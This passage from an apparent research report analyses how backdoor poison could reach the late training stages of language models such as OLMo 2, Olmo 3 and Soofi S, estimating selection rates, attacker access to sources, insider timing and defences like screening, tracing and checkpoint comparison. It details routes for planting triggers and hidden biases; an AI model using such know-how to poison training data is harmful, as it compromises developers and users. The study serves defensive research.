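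One of the two weak backdoors in their largest model also suggests that what poison teaches a model affects whether it survives post-training. With the same file-path trigger and the same amount of poison, one type of poison had a 92.7 percent success rate after post-training and another had only 3.2 percent. They suggest that the weaker type taught a response pattern that clean conversations could overwrite, while the stronger type taught something more like a belief, which nothing in post-training corrected. A hidden loyalty might last for the same reason, but this experiment placed all its poison at random, so it can't show when in training a belief is easiest to plant.

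The evidence on timing is more limited for dispositions than for triggers. The closest comparison, by Tice and colleagues, measures which of two written options a model picks in single questions. A model could pick the harmless option on such a test and still favour one side during a long task, where a hidden loyalty would do the most damage.

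## Which data enter the last stage and whether poison can be among them

An attacker can exploit the last stage only if poisoned text gets into the data that developers select for it. Several teams have published their data mixes in detail, so researchers can estimate how much of the text an outsider could have written and how many of an attacker's documents would be selected.

### What developers select

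Walsh and colleagues took almost half of OLMo 2 7B's 50-billion-token mix from the web. Each page had to pass two classifiers, one trained on clear explanations and model answers, the other on ratings of how academic and polished a page is. Much of the rest was mathematics, mostly generated by other language models, and FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions.

The next generation of the family relies less on web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 24 sources for its 100-billion-token mix, and about 58 percent of the tokens come from sources the team labels synthetic. The team saves small, valuable sources for this stage because they would have little effect among the trillions of tokens in pretraining. It also holds back question-and-answer and chat data, so some text reaches the model only near the end.

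A last stage can also be long. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model with about 32 billion parameters. Its annealing took 6.58 trillion tokens, a quarter of its training tokens. For this stage, the team dropped the lower tiers of web text, more than doubled the shares of German and instruction data, and raised the share of code from 14.6 to 16.4 percent. The share of mathematics fell from 6.0 to 5.2 percent.

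| Type of text | OLMo 2 7B, 50 billion tokens | Olmo 3, 100 billion tokens | Soofi S, 6.58 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 47% | 27% | 36% |
| Academic and reference works | 13% | 5% | 6% |
| Code | Almost none | 20% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 21% | 19% | 5% |
| Questions and answers | 2% | 14% | Counted elsewhere |
| Worked reasoning | Counted elsewhere | 8% | 12% |
| Instructions | 17% | 6% | 9% |
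| German text of all kinds | None | None | 15% |

The three teams sort their data differently, so the rows match only roughly.

Soofi S was still training at its peak learning rate when this stage began, and the rate took 5 trillion tokens to fall to a hundredth of the peak. If the decay had the usual one-minus-square-root shape, the learning rates over the stage add up to the same total as about 68,000 steps at the peak rate, compared with about 1,100 for OLMo 2 7B. Soofi S could therefore learn poison strongly at the start of the stage, but it would go through far more clean training afterwards.

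Some teams are less selective. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages and lowered its learning rate to zero over the last 10 percent of the run. In that stretch, 30 percent of the data came from books, news, encyclopedias and similar sources, and the other 70 percent was web text in the same proportions as before. An ordinary web page could therefore reach the last stage almost as easily as any other part of training.

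### Datasets shared between developers

Developers often reuse each other's last-stage data. The Olmo 3 team reused all 10.7 billion tokens of the OLMo 2 team's mathematics data, apart from some extra filtering to remove test questions. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*) then used the public Olmo 3 mix when mid-training their own 16-billion-parameter model, and Droste and colleagues took code and reasoning data from the same mix for Soofi S. A poisoned document in one public mix could therefore reach the last stage of models from several organisations.

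Some of this data came from individuals. The OLMo 2 mathematics data includes synthetic textbooks that one user had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Walsh and colleagues filtered them with a classifier that separates mathematical text from other text. There is no sign that anything was wrong with the textbooks, but a topic filter would not detect a backdoor, and the later teams reused the same material.

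Sharing data can also help defenders, because more people have a reason to examine it. But a document removed from the original source may remain in copies, which each team would have to clean separately.

### Concentration in a smaller mix

A poisoned document makes up a larger share of a small mix than of a large one, and it is tempting to conclude that it must have more effect there. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all. Their share of 5 trillion pretraining tokens would be

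$$\frac{420{,}000}{5\times10^{12}} \approx 0.0000084\%,$$

and their share of a 100-billion-token last stage would be

$$\frac{420{,}000}{10^{11}} \approx 0.00042\%.$$

The second share is 50 times the first. If the effect of poison were proportional to its share, five documents in the last stage would have the same effect as 250 in pretraining.

The evidence strongly suggests that the poison's share of the training data does not determine whether an attack succeeds. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed in the smallest training set, which had 6 billion tokens, although they made up about 0.0028 percent of it. That is almost seven times the share that 250 documents would have in a 100-billion-token mix. Yet 250 documents were enough for the 13B model, where their share was far smaller.

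For the same number of poisoned documents, a smaller mix leaves less clean text between them and after them. At OLMo 2 7B's batch size, 5 trillion tokens take about 1.2 million steps, so 250 evenly spaced documents would be about 4,800 steps apart. In a 100-billion-token stage, they would be about 95 steps apart. At the forgetting rate that Chang and colleagues measured for facts at their middle checkpoint, a model would lose about half of what it gained from one document within 95 steps and more than 90 percent within 4,800.

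If backdoors faded like that, closer spacing would help an attacker considerably. But Souly and colleagues tested fourfold changes in the amount of clean data, which also changed the spacing, and these made little difference. A fiftyfold change could still help the attacker somewhat.

A poisoned document halfway through a 100-billion-token stage has 50 billion tokens of that stage after it, while one halfway through 5 trillion tokens has 2.5 trillion after it. The break-even formula already includes this difference in later clean text as the retention advantage, so adding a separate bonus for concentration would count it twice.

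A source's share of the training data can grow much more than the number of times the model sees each document. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up about 0.1 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining data and 7.1 percent of the 50-billion-token mix used in the last stage, roughly a 75-fold increase. But each article appeared once in pretraining and once in each pass of the last stage, so a poisoned article would give the model only one extra exposure per pass.

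### How many documents make the selection

The calculation above also assumes that all 250 documents get into the smaller mix. For most web pages, this is very unlikely, because developers use only a small part of the text that passes their filters. The next table shows, for each source, how many of 250 poisoned documents would appear in the final mix if all 250 were already in that source's pool and developers sampled evenly from it.

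| Source | Share of the source in the mix | Expected number out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, selected web pages | 3.2% | 8 |
| OLMo 2, academic papers | 5.2% | 13 |
| OLMo 2, FLAN instructions | 50% | 125 |
| OLMo 2, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and mathematics | 100% | 250 |
| Olmo 3, selected web pages | 1.7% | 4 |
| Olmo 3, academic PDFs | 2.1% | 5 |
| Olmo 3, educational code | 47% | 117 |
| Olmo 3, science-heavy web crawl | 96% | 239 |

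The OLMo 2 rows are for the 50-billion-token mix. The Olmo 3 rows use shares of tokens to approximate shares of documents. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer forums.

Web pages are filtered again before this. Only about a fifth of the web documents in OLMo 2's pretraining data passed the stricter filter for the last stage. If 250 poisoned pages passed at that rate, about 50 would enter the pool and one or two would reach the 50-billion-token mix. The model would already have trained on all 250 during pretraining. For an attacker who publishes ordinary web pages, a smaller last stage mostly reduces the number of poisoned documents in it rather than making each one more effective.

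A poisoned page is much more likely to reach the last stage if it is in a small source that developers keep in full. For Olmo 3, a page in the science-heavy web crawl was over 50 times as likely to be in the final mix as one in the general web selection. Developers also repeat favoured sources. OLMo 2's 300-billion-token mix, which the team used for its larger models, contained Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and the mathematics data four times each.

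### Who can write to these sources

Outsiders can write to many of the sources that developers favour. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, answer questions on Stack Exchange or publish a code repository. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2023), who concluded that changing parts of the public web was a practical way to attack pretraining. That conclusion applies to training data in general and doesn't establish whether an attacker can reach a particular stage.

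An attacker has to add the text to a source before a developer copies it, which can be years before training. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's pretraining data dates from March 2023, although the model's report appeared in December 2025. Nobody could add poison to that copy later, but a poisoned passage already in it would remain even after Wikipedia's editors deleted the passage from the live site.

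For Stack Exchange, Walsh and colleagues kept only questions with an accepted answer and at least three votes, and only answers with at least five votes. In pretraining, they used code only from repositories with at least two stars, which other users give to show approval. These rules remove a lot of poor material, but someone who controls several accounts could easily meet them.

Filters are better at removing crude poison than poison hidden in well-written text. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and spam reduced Olmo 3's web data from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Even if a page ending in hundreds of random tokens passed these rules, it would probably get a low score from a classifier that rewards polished academic writing. A clear programming tutorial that contains a harmful command could score well, because the classifiers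 score how a text reads and don't check whether its author can be trusted.

Rewriting the data adds another barrier to poison. The Olmo 3 team used GPT-4o mini to turn its selected Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions before adding them to the mix, and used other models to rewrite mathematical web pages and Python code. Rewriting would often remove a trigger that depends on an exact string, but a false claim or a preference for one product over another could easily remain.

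A model with a hidden bias could also pass that bias on when it rewrites text, even if the result looks harmless, as happened with the number sequences and the German-speaking habit described earlier. When more than half of a mix is synthetic, the history of the models that produced it matters as well as the history of the web pages.

An attacker can get poison into mid-training by placing it in a dataset reserved for that stage, but its position within the stage is usually random because developers shuffle the data. Droste and colleagues, for example, mixed every type of text evenly throughout each phase. An outsider therefore cannot target the start of the decay, and some of the poisoned documents will fall near the end, where they have little effect.

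The supplier of a dataset can choose every document in it, though the developer may still filter, sample and shuffle them. An employee who controls the training order has far more power, because they could place documents around the start of the decay and make sure that no filter removed them. Estimates for a late attack with precise timing apply mainly to such an insider, and they overstate what someone who can only publish web pages could achieve.

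### Test questions in the annealing data

Droste and colleagues accidentally let unwanted text into the last stage. They built a dataset of rephrased questions, in English and German, from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks and used it in annealing. After the release, people examining the published dataset found that it also contained questions from GPQA, a test set that models are not supposed to train on.

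The cause was the label "train", which GPQA's only published set carries by default on Hugging Face even though GPQA has no training portion. The team's software selected data by that label and so treated the test questions as training questions. A wider check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks.

The team had tracked benchmark scores throughout annealing and noticed nothing unusual. The model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues describe the GPQA gain as slow inflation from diluted data. There is no way to tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the questions without a comparison run that left them out.

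A deliberate attack would be harder to notice than this mistake. The whole dataset of rephrased questions had 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the annealing pool and nearly 8,000 times as much text as 250 poisoned documents. The test questions also affected a score that the team was watching, while a backdoor should leave ordinary scores unchanged. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the team had published the data, which most developers do not do.

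The team now checks each dataset against a list based on its original publication, and compares the final mix with its test questions to find overlapping text. This is a sensible remedy for leaked tests, because developers know what text to look for, but they have no list of an attacker's triggers to check against.

### Checks before and after the last stage

A smaller mix takes less work to inspect, but it is still too large for people to read. Olmo 3's mix contains 236 million documents. Software can handle that many, and Olmo 3's developers have already done something similar with their academic PDFs. They used a 12-billion-parameter model to check the first page of each of about 156 million documents for sensitive personal information, and a smaller model to identify each document's type from its first 5,000 characters.

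Developers could screen a last-stage mix for poison in the same way. This should catch gibberish after a strange string quite easily. An ordinary-looking file path followed by a plausible command, the kind of backdoor that worked best for Hu and colleagues, would be harder to detect. Reading only the first page would also miss any poison further down.

A smaller dataset also makes it easier to find the source of a bad response. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that highlights stretches of a model's response that also occur in its training data and shows the documents containing them. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens. Only 34 billion of these come from sources added in mid-training, so an investigator who could rule out pretraining would have less than a hundredth as much text to search.

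Tracing would work best for a backdoor with a fixed response, such as a particular command, because the command would appear in the poisoned documents. It would help little with the gibberish backdoor, since the model produces new gibberish each time. Tracing also requires someone to notice the response first, which is unlikely if only the attacker knows the trigger.

Comparing checkpoints could help rule out pretraining as the source of a backdoor. Liu and colleagues released one from every major stage of training. If a suspicious prompt affects the checkpoint after mid-training but not the one before it, mid-training is the more likely source. Pretraining may still have contributed, because earlier poison may have brought the model close to the point where the backdoor starts to work. A backdoor may also become visible only after instruction tuning, in which case both checkpoints could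 look clean.

Many developers already make small trial runs that they could use to look for backdoors. To test a dataset, the Olmo 3 team usually mixes 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trains on the mix while lowering the learning rate, and compares benchmark scores. It made 80 such runs to choose among 25 sources of mathematics. Benchmark scores would not reveal a backdoor, but a team could prompt the trial models with rare strings and unusual phrases from the dataset and check whether any of these change the models' behaviour.

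Averaging separately trained models might weaken poison if each model trained on different documents. Walsh and colleagues built the larger OLMo 2 models by averaging three runs on a 100-billion-token mix and one on a 300-billion-token mix. If a web page was only in the larger mix, its updates entered the final weights at a quarter of their size. Liu and colleagues also combined models trained on different mixes. Both teams did this to improve the model. Averaging also dilutes useful documents that appear in only one run, and it does not protect against poison in a source that every run shares.

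Developers could also end training with especially carefully vetted text. This would keep new poison out of the end of training, but it might do little about poison the model had already learned, because backdoors fade slowly, and even more slowly at a low learning rate. After its main decay, Soofi S trained on another 1.58 trillion tokens at a hundredth of the peak learning rate. Those 62,590 steps have the same summed learning rate as only about 630 steps at the peak rate.

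The clean steps in the Pythia test near the end of pretraining add up to the equivalent of about 100 steps at the peak learning rate. If a backdoor weakens with the logarithm of this total, a final stretch of vetted data like Soofi S's would weaken it further, by slightly less than it weakened between the 10th and 100th clean steps in that test. This comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differ, but it suggests that even a very long stretch of vetted data could leave much of a strong backdoor in place.

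Vetted text would do more if it filled the whole decay, because the learning rate is still fairly high when the decay starts. It would also keep attackers out of the part of a warmup-stable-decay run where late poison is most likely to need fewer documents. How practical this is depends on the recipe. OLMo 2 7B would need 50 billion tokens of vetted text, but Soofi S would need 5 trillion, and a team cannot gather that much without using large amounts of text from the open web.
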